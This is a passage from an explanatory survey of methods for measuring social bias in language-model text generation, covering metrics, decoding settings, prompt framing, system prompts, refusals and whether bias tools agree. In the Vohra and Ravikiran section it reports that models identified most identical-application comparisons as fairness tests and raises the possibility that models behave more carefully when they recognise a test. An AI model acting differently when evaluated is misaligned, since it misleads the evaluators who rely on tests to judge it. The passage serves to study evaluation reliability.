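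The evaluator also has to shuffle the right units. Hung notes that when each survey respondent makes several choices, researchers should shuffle respondents rather than individual choices. The same reasoning applies to first names. If 17 female and 17 male names each have 1,000 texts, shuffling the texts separately could make the peculiarities of a few names look like a gender difference, which shuffling whole names avoids by keeping each name's texts together. Neither method accounts for a model's sensitivity to wording, so the evaluator still needs a paraphrase baseline.

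Dwivedi-Yu, Dwivedi and Schick (2024), in *FairPair*, built sampling noise into the metric itself. They had models continue prompts about John and otherwise identical prompts about Jane, then changed John to Jane in the finished texts. Both sets were now about Jane, so a scorer could not react to the name. Let B be the average difference in sentiment between texts from different sets, and V₁ and V₂ the average differences within each set. Their metric is

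F = B² / (V₁ × V₂),

which is close to 1 if texts from different sets differ no more than texts from the same set.

| Model | Within John's texts | Within Jane's texts | Between the sets | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tk-Instruct | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.344 | 1.00 |
| InstructGPT | 0.163 | 0.208 | 0.192 | 1.09 |

Only InstructGPT has a gap between the sets that its ordinary variation does not explain. Tk-Instruct looks much more biased because its raw difference is larger, but its texts about the same person vary just as much. B always needs a baseline because it compares individual texts rather than whole distributions, so more sampling would not bring it down to zero.

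### How alike the members of a group seem

A model could mention two groups equally often and equally favourably but give the members of one group nearly the same life story every time. *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous* (Lee, Montgomery and Lai, 2024) tested ChatGPT for this by measuring how similar its texts about each group were to one another. Texts about racial minority groups were more alike than texts about White Americans. The difference between genders was small.

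*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) distinguishes this kind of lost variety from erasure, in which a group hardly appears. Representation counts can detect erasure, but they don't measure how much the members of a group differ from one another.

Similarity studies usually rely on an encoder to compare the texts' meanings. *Probability of Differentiation Reveals Brittleness of Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) warns that encoders may introduce biases of their own. The alternative in its title is the chance that two randomly chosen outputs differ. If pᵢ is the share of outputs that give answer i, this chance is

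1 − Σ pᵢ².

Ten equally common answers give 0.9, while two answers with shares of 80% and 20% give 0.32. The bias was not robust in this study, so the earlier results may be partly due to the encoders.

Another possible explanation is that models choose their words more predictably when writing about marginalised groups. *Homogeneity Bias as Differential Sampling Uncertainty in Language Models* (Lee and Jeon, 2025) originally reported this pattern for GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3.2. The revised version covers six models and finds very little difference between groups in the uncertainty of word choice, although the texts about marginalised groups were still more similar to one another by the encoder's measure. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* cites it for the original claim, which now looks doubtful. The revised results do not rule out homogeneity, since a model can tell the same story about resilience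 in many different words.

Evaluators must also decide how much variety to expect. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) uses real people as the standard. It compares a model's answers on behalf of each person with that person's own answers, and counts how often the model's answers are closer than the person's own to the average of the person's group. The baseline among people is about 50%. The researchers tested seven models on six demographic attributes, shuffling the group labels 10,000 times for each combination. Five models had significant results even after a strict correction for running 42 tests. This method requires survey data from the people the model imitates, which an evaluator of invented stories would not have.

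### Typical outputs and the worst outputs

Means and distances describe a model's outputs as a whole, so they can hide rare but serious failures. Suppose a classifier rates 1,000 texts about each of two groups for toxicity, from 0 to 1. All the texts about group A score 0.05. Of the texts about group B, 990 score 0.04 and 10 score 0.95.

| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean toxicity | 0.050 | 0.049 |
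| Share of texts above 0.5 | 0% | 1% |
| Highest score | 0.05 | 0.95 |

All the highly toxic texts are about B, even though the mean slightly favours B and the Wasserstein distance is only about 0.02. In Huang and colleagues' terms, a high cutoff would isolate those texts, whereas the distance averages over all cutoffs. Reading only the model's most likely continuation would be worse because, as Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues point out, it may be harmless while the less likely ones are extremely problematic.

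The highest toxicity score in a set of texts depends heavily on the size of the set. If 1% of texts about a group are highly toxic, a set of 25 has a 22% chance of containing at least one, and a set of 500 has a 99% chance. Comparing the worst outputs is therefore fair only if every group has the same number of texts.

Whether to measure typical or worst outputs depends on the harm. A violent threat matters to the person who reads it even if such threats are rare, so a low average is not enough. But an evaluator who checked only the worst outputs would miss a model that made every woman's job reference slightly less enthusiastic than a man's, because no single letter would stand out.

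## How prompts, sampling and scoring tools change the result

Unlike the choice between typical and worst outputs, choices such as how many tokens to generate or which toxicity classifier to use have little to do with harm, but they can still change the conclusion. Experimental bias is a systematic distortion of the result caused by the evaluator's choices rather than by the model.

Suppose that in everyday use a model writes toxic text about women 1 percentage point more often than about men. An evaluator tests it with unusually provocative prompts and finds gaps of 2.8, 3.1 and 3.1 points in three runs. The 1 point is bias in the model, the extra 2 points are experimental bias from the prompts, and the differences between the runs are random noise. Generating more texts would reduce the noise, but the average gap would stay near 3 points.

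In practice nobody knows the 1-point figure, so an evaluator can only change one choice at a time and check whether the result moves by more than chance would explain. If the evaluator switches toxicity classifiers, the texts stay the same, so if the two classifiers disagree about which group's texts are more toxic, at least one of them is wrong. Changing the temperature, however, makes the model write different texts. Both results may then be correct for their own settings, but presenting either one as a fact about the model in general would be misleading.

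### One experiment, many ratios

Akyürek and colleagues varied these choices one by one in 2022, using GPT-2 and GPT-3, which are now several generations old. They usually sampled 20 continuations of each prompt and compared the groups by the ratio of their mean scores. These are GPT-2's female-to-male toxicity ratios for two prompt sets:

| New tokens | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
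| BOLD prompts | 1.07 | 1.35 | 1.30 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| HONEST prompts | 1.27 | 1.39 | 1.22 | 1.31 | 1.23 |

With the BOLD prompts, texts about women scored almost the same for toxicity as texts about men at 10 tokens, but 43% higher at 50 tokens. The HONEST prompts show no such trend. Part of the explanation may be that the classifier also scored the prompt, and at 10 tokens GPT-2 had written only about half of the scored text.

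The choice of metric also mattered. On the same BOLD texts, sentiment scores barely differed by gender at any length, but regard scores for women fell slowly as the texts grew longer.

For GPT-3, Akyürek and colleagues compared two toxicity tools, Detoxify and Perspective API (a scoring service from the company Jigsaw), on the same texts:

| Prompts | Temperature | New tokens | Detoxify | Perspective API |
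|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOLD | 1.0 | 10 | 1.83 | 0.85 |
| BOLD | 1.0 | 30 | 1.62 | 0.83 |
| BOLD | 0.6 | 10 | 1.60 | 0.84 |
| BOLD | 0.6 | 30 | 1.61 | 0.83 |
| HONEST | 1.0 | 10 | 1.22 | 1.30 |
| HONEST | 1.0 | 30 | 1.31 | 1.29 |
| HONEST | 0.6 | 10 | 1.46 | 1.41 |
| HONEST | 0.6 | 30 | 1.88 | 1.36 |

On the BOLD texts, Detoxify measured more toxicity for women, while Perspective API measured less. On the HONEST texts, both measured more for women. An evaluator who compared the tools only on HONEST would not have seen that they can disagree.

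Decoding settings could also reverse a result. When GPT-2 generated 10 tokens from BOLD prompts, its texts were more toxic for men at a temperature of 0.6 and more toxic for women at 1.0. With beam search on the HONEST prompts, the ratio ranged from 0.82 to 1.65, depending on the length of the generated text and how many partial texts the software kept.

Akyürek and colleagues varied which of the 20 continuations they counted. The toxicity ratio of Hispanic and Latino Americans to European Americans was 1.32 when they kept only the most toxic continuation, and 1.05 when they kept the ten most toxic.

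### Which of these results hold up

The study's most striking number, a toxicity ratio of 18 between texts about Sikhism and texts about Hinduism, is also its least reliable. That was the ratio at 10 tokens, and at 40 tokens it was 3.8. The ratio is unreliable because BOLD's 12 prompts about Hinduism yield only 240 texts, and probably almost none are toxic. When Dhamala and colleagues tested their models on BOLD's religious prompts, only those about Islam, Christianity and atheism produced any toxic texts.

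Dividing by such a small number makes the ratio unstable. Suppose the mean toxicity score is 0.018 for Sikhism and 0.001 for Hinduism, a ratio of 18. If one of the 240 Hinduism texts had scored 0.9, the Hinduism mean would have risen to about 0.0047 and the ratio would have fallen to 3.8. The gender comparison uses about 64,000 texts, so a single text cannot change it much.

The comparison of sentiment tools is also hard to interpret, because one of the tools is not clearly identified. VADER gave a female-to-male ratio of 1.03 for GPT-2 and a second tool gave 0.94, which would reverse the direction of a small bias. Akyürek and colleagues describe the second tool as a DistilBERT model that learned sentiment from SQuAD, but SQuAD is a collection of reading-comprehension questions, and their link leads to a model that answers such questions. If they used that model, its scores do not measure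 sentiment, and if the link is a mistake, readers cannot tell which tool they used.

The tables also lack confidence intervals, so small differences, such as 1.35 at 20 tokens versus 1.30 at 30, may be noise. The fall from 1.32 to 1.05 is more informative. The two ratios are compatible because one describes the worst output a user might see and the other is closer to a typical output.

The disagreement between the toxicity tools is the strongest finding. It appeared in all four samples of BOLD texts, always in the same direction and at nearly the same size, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Akyürek and colleagues left the human ratings column in their results empty, so we cannot tell from the study which tool was closer to people's judgement. The results for length and temperature are plausible, but they come from two old models, so we cannot tell how large these effects are today.

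Detoxify also flagged texts that, like the earlier one about the bride, were not hostile to the person in the prompt. Akyürek and colleagues suggest testing in the opposite direction as well, by prompting with the undesirable trait, as in "Math is difficult for", and checking which gender the model supplies.

### Decoding methods and the variety of the text

A year earlier, Sheng and colleagues had included a decoding experiment in their survey. They generated texts with GPT, GPT-2 and XLNet, another early language model, using four decoding methods, and scored them with several published metrics. These are the results for GPT-2, where lower scores mean less bias:

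| Decoding method | Individual fairness score | Gendered co-occurrence score | Different words used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.19 | 1.90 | 845 |
| Greedy search | 0.19 | 1.91 | 880 |
| Top-k sampling | 0.32 | 2.00 | 2,117 |
| Nucleus sampling | 0.36 | 2.00 | 3,443 |

GPT-2 looks almost twice as biased under nucleus sampling as under greedy search when measured by the individual fairness score, which compares the sentiment of texts generated from counterfactual prompts. But beam and greedy search also produced much less varied text, and less varied text gets a better score. For example, one beam search continuation described a Black person as "known for his blackness, but he was also known for his blackness", and XLNet's greedy continuation of "Raven is known for her" was a string of quotation marks.

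Much of this score's increase under sampling would occur even without bias. Sheng and colleagues generated one text per prompt to compute it, which makes finite-sample inflation as large as possible under sampling, while greedy search produces none. The co-occurrence score, which pools words from all the texts, rose by only about 5%.

Regard moved in the opposite direction. The table shows average regard on a scale from −1 to 1, from 1,000 texts per group:

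| Model | Decoding method | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | Top-k | −0.20 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| GPT | Nucleus | −0.23 | −0.14 | 0.09 |
| GPT-2 | Top-k | −0.19 | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| GPT-2 | Nucleus | −0.33 | −0.16 | 0.17 |
| XLNet | Top-k | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| XLNet | Nucleus | −0.20 | −0.15 | 0.05 |

Nucleus sampling narrowed the gap in average regard in all three models, but it also made the texts about both groups more negative. The narrowing in GPT-2 could be due to chance, but that is less likely given the same pattern in all three models. In GPT-2, the difference in the share of negative texts hardly changed (11 percentage points under top-k and 10 under nucleus sampling). The gap in average regard shrank mainly because the model produced fewer positive texts about white people, which few readers would call an improvement.

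The decoding method may not be the only cause of this. The top-k runs also used a temperature of 0.7, which favours likely words, and Sheng and colleagues mention no temperature for nucleus sampling.

### Temperature in later studies

Later studies have not found a consistent relationship between temperature and bias. *DIF* (2025), a benchmark of implicit bias, found that changing the temperature added a lot of noise to the scores but produced no clear pattern across models. In *FAIRGAMER* (2025), which tests the decisions of video game characters, raising DeepSeek-V3.2's temperature from 0 to 1 improved its fairness score by at most about 5%. *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that bias could rise and then fall as the temperature changed, and that no single temperature minimised it for every model.

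*SPAGBias* (2026), which measures whether models associate places with men or women, also found little effect for most models, but it describes how a very low temperature can exaggerate a preference. Suppose a model gives "he" a probability of 51% and "she" 49% at a temperature of 1. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales them to add up to 100%. "He" then has a probability of 60% at a temperature of 0.1 and 98% at 0.01. Greedy search would choose "he" every time. A test that counts how often men and women appear would then show an extreme imbalance, even though the original probabilities were almost equal.

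A high temperature makes unlikely text, including rare insults, more common. An evaluator who counts toxic outputs might therefore find more bias at a high temperature, while one who counts male and female characters might find less. This may be why the studies disagree, and it means no general correction can convert a score at one temperature into a score at another.

Most of these tests used short or fixed answers, so the effect of temperature on longer free text may be different.

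### Asking about groups singly or side by side

The wording of a request can matter more than the temperature. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models' treatment of different groups changes when a question mentions two groups instead of one. In one example, a school is hiring a maths teacher. In the isolated version, the model answers separate prompts about whether the school should hire Mary and whether it should hire James. In the comparative version, it chooses between them.

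The study adapted existing benchmarks to an isolated and a comparative format and ran ten open-weight models on them, with 25 answers per prompt. The models had to reason step by step and finish with "Yes" or "No" in the isolated format, or "A" or "B" in the comparative one. Each comparison appeared in both orders so that a tendency to pick the first option would cancel out. The prompts gave no information that could justify preferring either side.

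They measured the result with a parity gap:

PG = (1/|C|) × Σ (P⁺(c) − P⁻(c)).

The sum covers all contexts c in the set C, and |C| is the number of contexts. In the isolated version, P⁺ and P⁻ are the probabilities that the model answers "Yes" about each of the two groups or statements. In the comparative version, they are the probabilities that it chooses each one. If a model answers "Yes" about James 80% of the time and about Mary 78% of the time, the isolated gap is 0.02 in favour of James. If it chooses James in 70% of the direct comparisons and Mary in 30%, the comparative gap is 0.4.

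The table shows the range for gender across the ten models. The isolated figures are derived from the published differences between the two settings, so they are approximate and show only the size of the gap.

| Benchmark | What the model favours when the gap is positive | Isolated gap | Comparative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet | Stereotypical sentences | 0.23 to 0.46 | 0.51 to 0.65 |
| RedditBias | Stereotypical sentences | 0.02 to 0.16 | 0.51 to 0.82 |
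| BBQ | Stereotypical answers | 0.00 to 0.04 | 0.06 to 0.34 |
| DiscrimEvalGen | Giving women an advantage | 0.00 to 0.05 | 0.03 to 0.77 |
| DecodingTrust-Toxicity | Attributing toxic statements to men | 0.15 to 1.00 | 0.45 to 0.99 |

The comparative gap was significantly larger in 46 of the 50 combinations of model and benchmark. Its direction varied. Models relied on gender stereotypes in BBQ but favoured women when assigning advantages. The difference between the formats disappeared when the prompt contained enough information to answer the question.

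The isolated and comparative gaps are not on the same scale, so Marcuzzi and colleagues' conclusion that isolated tests give an illusion of fairness is only one reading of the results. Suppose a model rates James very slightly above Mary and rates both as good enough to hire. It would answer "Yes" for both, an isolated gap of 0, and could choose James in every comparison, a gap of 1, because of the same tiny difference in ratings. Which gap matters depends on how the model is used. A school with one vacancy would turn Mary away every time, while a school that hires everyone who is qualified would treat them equally.

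Removing the instruction to reason also shrank the gap, from 0.77 to 0.24 for Llama-3.1-70B on DiscrimEvalGen and from 0.77 to 0.00 for GPT-OSS-120B on RedditBias. But a small gap doesn't prove that a model is fair. Each pair appears in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would also score 0.

When Marcuzzi and colleagues added the option "Prefer not to answer", the models chose it in 80% to almost 100% of the BBQ comparisons. The remaining answers were often still skewed, but very few users would receive a skewed answer when the models decline this often. Asking the models to choose at random did not reliably remove the preference either. Llama-3.1-70B still had a gap of 0.72 on DiscrimEvalGen.

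### When the framing made no difference

A study of charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) then tested whether a similar effect occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, asking them to rate applicants, accept or reject them, and rank them in groups of four. Only the applicants' names signalled race and gender.

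None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple tests. The main test for a reversal in hiring was too imprecise to rule one out by itself. With 12,000 more ranked places, Vohra and Ravikiran could rule out a ranking penalty as large as the biggest one in the aid study for hiring, but not for lending or triage.

Differences between the studies may explain why Vohra and Ravikiran's results contrast with those of Marcuzzi and colleagues. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties, and the models always tied candidates with identical applications, so the researchers had to vary the quality of the applications to get a preference. They also switched off reasoning where they could, and the comparative gaps that Marcuzzi and colleagues found were much smaller without reasoning. Framing therefore has an effect in some tests, but the effect isn't a general property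 of language models.

In the hiring, lending and triage study, list order had the clearest effect. Candidates listed first gained 0.11 ranking positions on average, which was comparable to or larger than any demographic difference. An evaluator who always listed the white candidate first could have mistaken this order effect for racial bias.

Vohra and Ravikiran reworded the instructions for some of the hiring applications. When they compared the same applications, the rewording changed Black applicants' ratings by −0.01 points relative to white applicants' ratings. It had first seemed to lower them by 0.32 points because the Black names in that subset happened to be on weaker applications.

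The models may also have recognised the tests. When asked an open-ended question about the purpose of a request, they described 89% of the comparisons between identical applications as tests of fairness or bias, but only 2% of the comparisons between varied applications. If a model behaves more carefully when it recognises a test, obvious counterfactual prompts could make it look less biased than it is in ordinary use.

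### From fixed answers to free text

Both studies used fixed answers, so their numbers do not apply to open-domain generation. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) shows that the answer format can change how models rank on bias. The study gave three small models the same 360 questions from BBQ as multiple choice, as statements to rate, and as free-text questions. Mistral-7B was the most biased of the three with multiple choice and the least biased with free text.

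Models probably had lower bias scores when they could write freely because they more often avoided a direct answer. Another language model sorted the free answers into the original categories, and it put refusals, non-committal replies and correct remarks that the question was unanswerable into one category. The lower scores therefore do not prove that the models were less prone to stereotypes, because the models may only have expressed fewer stereotypes that the sorting could detect.

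Evaluators of free text therefore have a reason to vary the number of people in a prompt. A request for one employee's job reference resembles the isolated format, and a request for a report on which of two employees deserves promotion resembles the comparative one. An evaluator who tests only single references could miss a bias that appears when the model has to put one person ahead of another. The size of that bias in free text has not yet been measured.

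### The system prompt

A chatbot's free text also depends on its system prompt, the instructions that a company places before the conversation and that users rarely see. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, asked six commercial models for 200-word descriptions of 50 demographic groups. They told each model who it was talking to, either in the system prompt or in the user's message.

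They then measured how much the description of a group depended on the audience. If s is the negative sentiment of the description of group j for audience i, the score for that group is

B(j) = highest s over all audiences − lowest s over all audiences.

The average over all groups was higher with the system prompt in five of the six models. The increase was largest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 0.335, and there was practically no difference for GPT-4o-mini. For example, when the system prompt specified a socialist audience, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists "serve to maintain the status quo", but it described them neutrally when the user's message identified the user as a socialist.

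However, the system prompt also told the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity", whereas the user's message only stated the identity. The model may have taken the extra instruction as a request to write from a socialist point of view. The experiment shows that a system prompt can change measured bias considerably, but it does not isolate the effect of where the identity is stated. The score also depends on the two most extreme of 50 audiences, so one unusual text can raise it.

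A test with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant" may not predict how the same model behaves inside a company's product. Neumann and colleagues told the models not to refuse, which made the models' texts easier to compare but removed a behaviour that users would encounter.

### Refusals

Evaluators often discard refusals before scoring, because a reply such as "I can't assist with that request" contains nothing to analyse. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) examined what this removes. They asked three small models about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions, in prompts about renting a room to them or working with them. Gemma 3 and Mistral never refused. Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. In a second set of prompts, about practical decisions such as housing assistance, it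 refused 58 of 60 about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans.

Keeping the refusals doesn't solve the problem if the scorer treats them as unbiased. Let r be the share of prompts that the model refuses and m the share of its actual answers that are biased. The measured share of biased replies is then

(1 − r) × m.

Suppose 30% of Llama's answers about each nationality are biased. If refusals count as unbiased responses, Llama's refusal rates from the first set of prompts would give a bias rate of 20% for Americans but only 8.5% for North Koreans. North Koreans would look better treated because the model refused more often. Discarding the refusals would give 30% for both. Neither result would show that Llama answered prompts about North Koreans less than half as often as prompts about Americans.

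None of the seven scoring tools that Kashif and colleagues tried detected this difference. Including refusals lowered the measured disparity against North Koreans from a ratio of 2.16 to 1.95 when answers were scored with a list of biased words. The disparity also fell with the two judge models that could tell biased answers from unbiased ones. One ratio rose, from 0.79 to 1.18, when answers were scored with HurtLex, the word list behind the HONEST metric. It rose only because the software split "can't" into "can" and "t", and "can" is on the list. Without that entry, the ratio was 0.77.

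Even refusal counts depend on small technical choices. Twenty of Llama's refusals about North Koreans in the second set used a curved apostrophe in "can't", which the original search pattern did not match. Missing them would have reduced the ratio of refusal rates from 1.76 to 1.15.

These results come from one small model that refused and two that did not, and Llama may have been reacting to sanctions on North Korea rather than to nationality. But *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also found uneven refusals. Every model it tested refused most often when a request concerned Jews or Muslims, and least often when it concerned Taoists. That study used requests for harmful content about a group, so a refusal protects the group, and it is unfair to protect some groups less than others. Refusing a request for housing advice instead withholds help. An evaluator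 therefore needs to know what the prompts asked for to tell from refusal rates which group the model treats worse.

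## Whether different bias metrics agree

If two metrics both measure gender bias, models that score badly on one should tend to score badly on the other. Researchers call this convergent validity. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) argues that metrics that capture even part of the same bias should correlate at least weakly, and that if they do not, they measure different things.

Agreement between bias metrics would be useful evidence, but metrics that share a flaw can agree and still be wrong. Agreement is more convincing when the metrics use different prompts and scorers.

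### Why two metrics might disagree

Suppose an evaluator ranks ten chatbots for gender bias in two ways, once from the job references they write and once from their hiring decisions, and the rankings have nothing in common. This could happen for three reasons:

- The metrics may be unreliable. If the evaluator used only 12 reference prompts, another 12 might have produced a different ranking.
- The models may be too alike. A metric that easily separates a very biased model from a fair one may still fail to put ten similar models in order.
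- The metrics may measure different constructs. A model could write weaker references for women and still prefer women when it has to choose whom to hire.

Reliability sets a limit on how well two metrics can agree. Even if they measure exactly the same construct, the correlation to expect between them is only

√(reliability of metric 1 × reliability of metric 2).

Two metrics with a reliability of 0.3 would correlate at about 0.3 even if they measured the same construct. Comparing similar models lowers the correlation further, because noise then accounts for more of the difference between their scores. A low correlation is evidence that two metrics measure different constructs only if both are reliable for the models being compared.

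### Three prompt sets with the same scorer

Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2024), in *Why Don't Prompt-Based Fairness Metrics Correlate?*, compared BOLD, HONEST and HolisticBias on ten older models, the largest being GPT-J with 6 billion parameters. They replaced the original scorers with a single toxicity classifier. For each model, they added up how far the toxicity of texts about each group was from the average across groups. The study therefore mainly compared three prompt sets, rather than metrics at different granularities.

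HolisticBias and HONEST had a correlation of 0.30 on gender bias, and HolisticBias and BOLD had a correlation of 0.18 on religious bias. These correlations were calculated across ten models, which are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval around 0.30 runs from about −0.41 to 0.78, which includes both no agreement and fairly strong agreement.

Zayed and colleagues name six causes of low correlation:

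| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Sentence structure | A prompt in the active or the passive voice |
| Wording | "The U.S." or "America" |
| Source of the prompts | Some prompts resemble a model's training data more than others |
| Way of scoring bias | HONEST originally counts hurtful words, while BOLD uses toxicity, sentiment, regard and other scores |
| Meaning of the prompts | HONEST's prompts may invite hurtful completions more than BOLD's do |
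| Groups covered | For gender, BOLD covers actors and actresses, while HolisticBias also covers transgender and non-binary people |

Averaging over many prompts could reduce the effects of sentence structure and wording, but not the effect of covering different groups. The scoring method cannot explain the correlations of 0.30 and 0.18, because all three prompt sets used the same scorer. The study does not measure how much each of the other causes contributed.

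### Raising the correlation by choosing prompts

To make the metrics agree, Zayed and colleagues developed a method called CAIRO. It has three steps:

1. ChatGPT, Llama 2 and Mistral each write five paraphrases of the original prompts, which gives 15 new versions.
2. The software forms combinations of these versions, always including the original, and computes every model's bias score for each combination.
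3. For each pair of metrics, it keeps the combinations whose scores have the highest correlation across the ten models.

CAIRO raised the correlation to 0.90 for gender and 0.98 for religion, partly because its third step searches for combinations of paraphrases that give a high correlation. If the software picks five of the 15 paraphrases for each metric, it has 3,003 combinations per metric and about 9 million pairs of combinations to choose from. With ten models and two unrelated metrics, about one pair in 5,000 would reach 0.90 by chance. The combinations overlap, so the pairs are far from 9 million independent attempts, but the search still makes a high correlation much easier to get, and the published p-values do not account for this.

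Zayed and colleagues used the same ten models to choose the prompts and to compute the final correlations, so the study cannot show that the chosen prompts would make the metrics agree on other models. A better test would be to choose the prompts using some models and compute the correlation on others.

The average correlation over all the combinations is more informative. It did not rise in the same way when each combination included more paraphrases. If random effects of wording had been the main cause of the disagreement, averaging them out should have brought the metrics into closer agreement.

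There is some evidence that the search found more than chance patterns. CAIRO failed to produce high correlations between HolisticBias and BOLD for gender and race, where the two cover different groups. A search that could make any two metrics agree would have succeeded there. However, the choice of prompts also changed how the models ranked. Only two of the five models with the most religious bias before CAIRO were still among the top five afterwards. The metrics agreed better on the new ranking, but the study does not show that it was more accurate than the old one. Zayed and colleagues accept that correlated metrics may still measure the wrong proxy.

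### Ten tools on the same models

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, compared ten whole tools for measuring occupational gender bias, each with its own prompts and scoring method. They ran the tools on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.2. Together, the tools had 268 items about 40 occupations. They converted the results to a common scale, on which a positive score means that a model favours men or follows the stereotype, and a negative score means that it favours women.

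| Tool | What the model has to do | Average score | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked Personas | Describe a person | +0.57 | 0.39 |
| WinoBias | Work out whom a pronoun refers to | +0.27 | 0.57 |
| OpinionQA | Answer a survey about work | +0.19 | 0.04 |
| Discrim-Eval | Make yes/no decisions about named people | 0.00 | −1.89 |
| BOLD | Continue a text | −0.04 | −0.09 |
| Reference Letters | Write a job reference | −0.04 | −0.23 |
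| Hiring | Choose one of two equal candidates | −0.37 | 0.56 |
| BiasLab | Agree or disagree with mirrored statements | −0.38 | 0.11 |

The other two tools, BBQ and BiasAsker, could hardly tell the models apart, because most of the models almost always gave the neutral answer.

Guey and colleagues counted a tool as detecting bias if the average size of the models' scores, ignoring their sign, had a confidence interval that excluded zero. All eight tools in the table met this criterion, but it is too easy to meet because an average of sizes, like a distance between distributions, is above zero even when the scores differ from zero only by chance. Discrim-Eval met it with an average size of 0.04, although its positive and negative scores cancelled out. The evidence of bias is stronger for Marked Personas, WinoBias, OpinionQA, Hiring and BiasLab, whose average signed scores kept the same sign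 in at least 95% of resamples of the items.

### How reliable each tool was

The last column of the table shows split-half reliability. To compute it, the researcher divides a tool's items into two halves, scores every model on each half and correlates the two sets of scores. Half a test is less reliable than the whole test, so the researcher then adjusts the correlation r with the Spearman–Brown formula:

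reliability = 2r / (1 + r).

WinoBias had a reliability of 0.57, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.4 between its halves. Hiring was the only other tool to reach even this moderate level. A negative value means the two halves ranked the models in roughly opposite orders, so the tool gave no usable ranking. The formula exaggerates negative values, which is why a correlation of −0.49 between Discrim-Eval's halves became a reliability of −1.89.

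These estimates are very uncertain because each tool had only 12 to 40 items. The 95% interval for Marked Personas runs from −0.20 to 0.97.

### Agreement on the ranking

Guey and colleagues measured agreement between the tools with Kendall's W. If m tools rank n models, let Rᵢ be the sum of the ranks that model i receives, and R̄ the average of these sums. Then

W = 12 × Σ (Rᵢ − R̄)² / (m² × (n³ − n)).

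Suppose three tools rank models A, B and C. If all three put A first, B second and C third, the models' ranks sum to 3, 6 and 9, and W is 1. If the rankings are ABC, BCA and CAB, each model's ranks sum to 6, and W is 0. If the rankings from m tools are unrelated, W averages 1/m, which is 0.125 for eight tools.

The researchers ranked the models by the absolute value of their scores. They excluded Claude Sonnet 4, which had refused every Hiring question, leaving nine models ranked by eight tools. W was 0.07, and 83% of 20,000 random shuffles of the rankings gave a W at least as high (p = 0.83). The tools agreed no better than chance on which models were most biased.

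Low reliability could explain much of this. If all eight tools had measured exactly the same construct with the reliabilities in the table (counting the negative ones as zero), the average correlation between their rankings would have been only about 0.10, and W about 0.21. W had to exceed 0.23 to be significant, so the test would probably have missed the agreement. The actual W was lower than 0.21, which is some evidence against a single construct but does not rule one out.

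### The control with six weaker models

Guey and colleagues also tested whether the ten models were too alike to rank. They added six older or smaller models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.2 3B, and ran six of the eight tools on them. With all 16 models, reliability rose from 0.39 to 0.71 for Marked Personas, from 0.11 to 0.22 for BiasLab and from 0.04 to 0.13 for OpinionQA. These increases support the idea that the tools had looked less reliable because the original models were similar.

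Agreement between the tools did not improve. W was 0.13 for all 16 models and 0.11 for the six weaker ones alone, and neither value was significant. Only two of the six tools gave the weaker group a higher bias score than the original ten. Guey and colleagues conclude that the tools probably measure different constructs, but do not regard this as proven.

The larger panel made some tools more reliable, but not reliable enough for a lack of agreement to show that they measure different constructs. The researchers did not run WinoBias and Hiring, the two most reliable tools, on the weaker models. Of the other six, Discrim-Eval and Reference Letters still had negative reliability. Even if Marked Personas and OpinionQA measured the same thing, they would correlate at only about 0.30, because their reliabilities were 0.71 and 0.13.

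### Free descriptions and forced choices

The direction of the bias is better evidence that the metrics measure different constructs. When models wrote free descriptions of people or resolved pronouns, their output tended to follow male stereotypes. When they had to choose between two equal candidates, they favoured women. Guey and colleagues attribute this difference to the format, since a model's default output can remain stereotypical while its explicit decisions overcorrect.

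Discrim-Eval and OpinionQA are exceptions to this pattern. Discrim-Eval also tests decisions, but its average score was zero. In OpinionQA the model has to pick an answer, but the scores were in the same direction as those for the free descriptions. The common scale also combines following stereotypes with favouring men, and these can conflict. For example, describing a nurse as a woman follows a stereotype without favouring men.

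Models' rankings also change when scores on different tools lean in opposite directions. A model that leans further towards men than the others on every tool will have a large score on Marked Personas, where all the scores are positive, but a score near zero on Hiring, where most models favour women. Mistral Large, for example, had the highest score of any model on Marked Personas (+0.75) and WinoBias (+0.83), but scored 0.00 on Hiring. Ranked by the absolute size of its score, it is the most biased model on the first two tools and the least biased on the third.

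The more reliable tools may partly agree on which models lean further towards men, even though they disagree on which models are most biased. In the published scores, the rank correlation between WinoBias and Hiring is about −0.60 when models are ranked by the size of their scores, ignoring sign, but about +0.55 when the signs are kept. With signs included, Marked Personas also correlates positively with both, at about 0.5. None of these correlations is significant by itself with nine models, and BiasLab does not fit the pattern, because Mistral Large leaned furthest towards women there.

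Guey and colleagues' own check gives this some support. Keeping the signs for all eight tools raised W to 0.21 (p = 0.09). They discount the result because the signed scores partly rank models by how much they favour women. But an evaluator who wants to know which way a model leans would find this agreement useful.

### Age, social class and the study's limits

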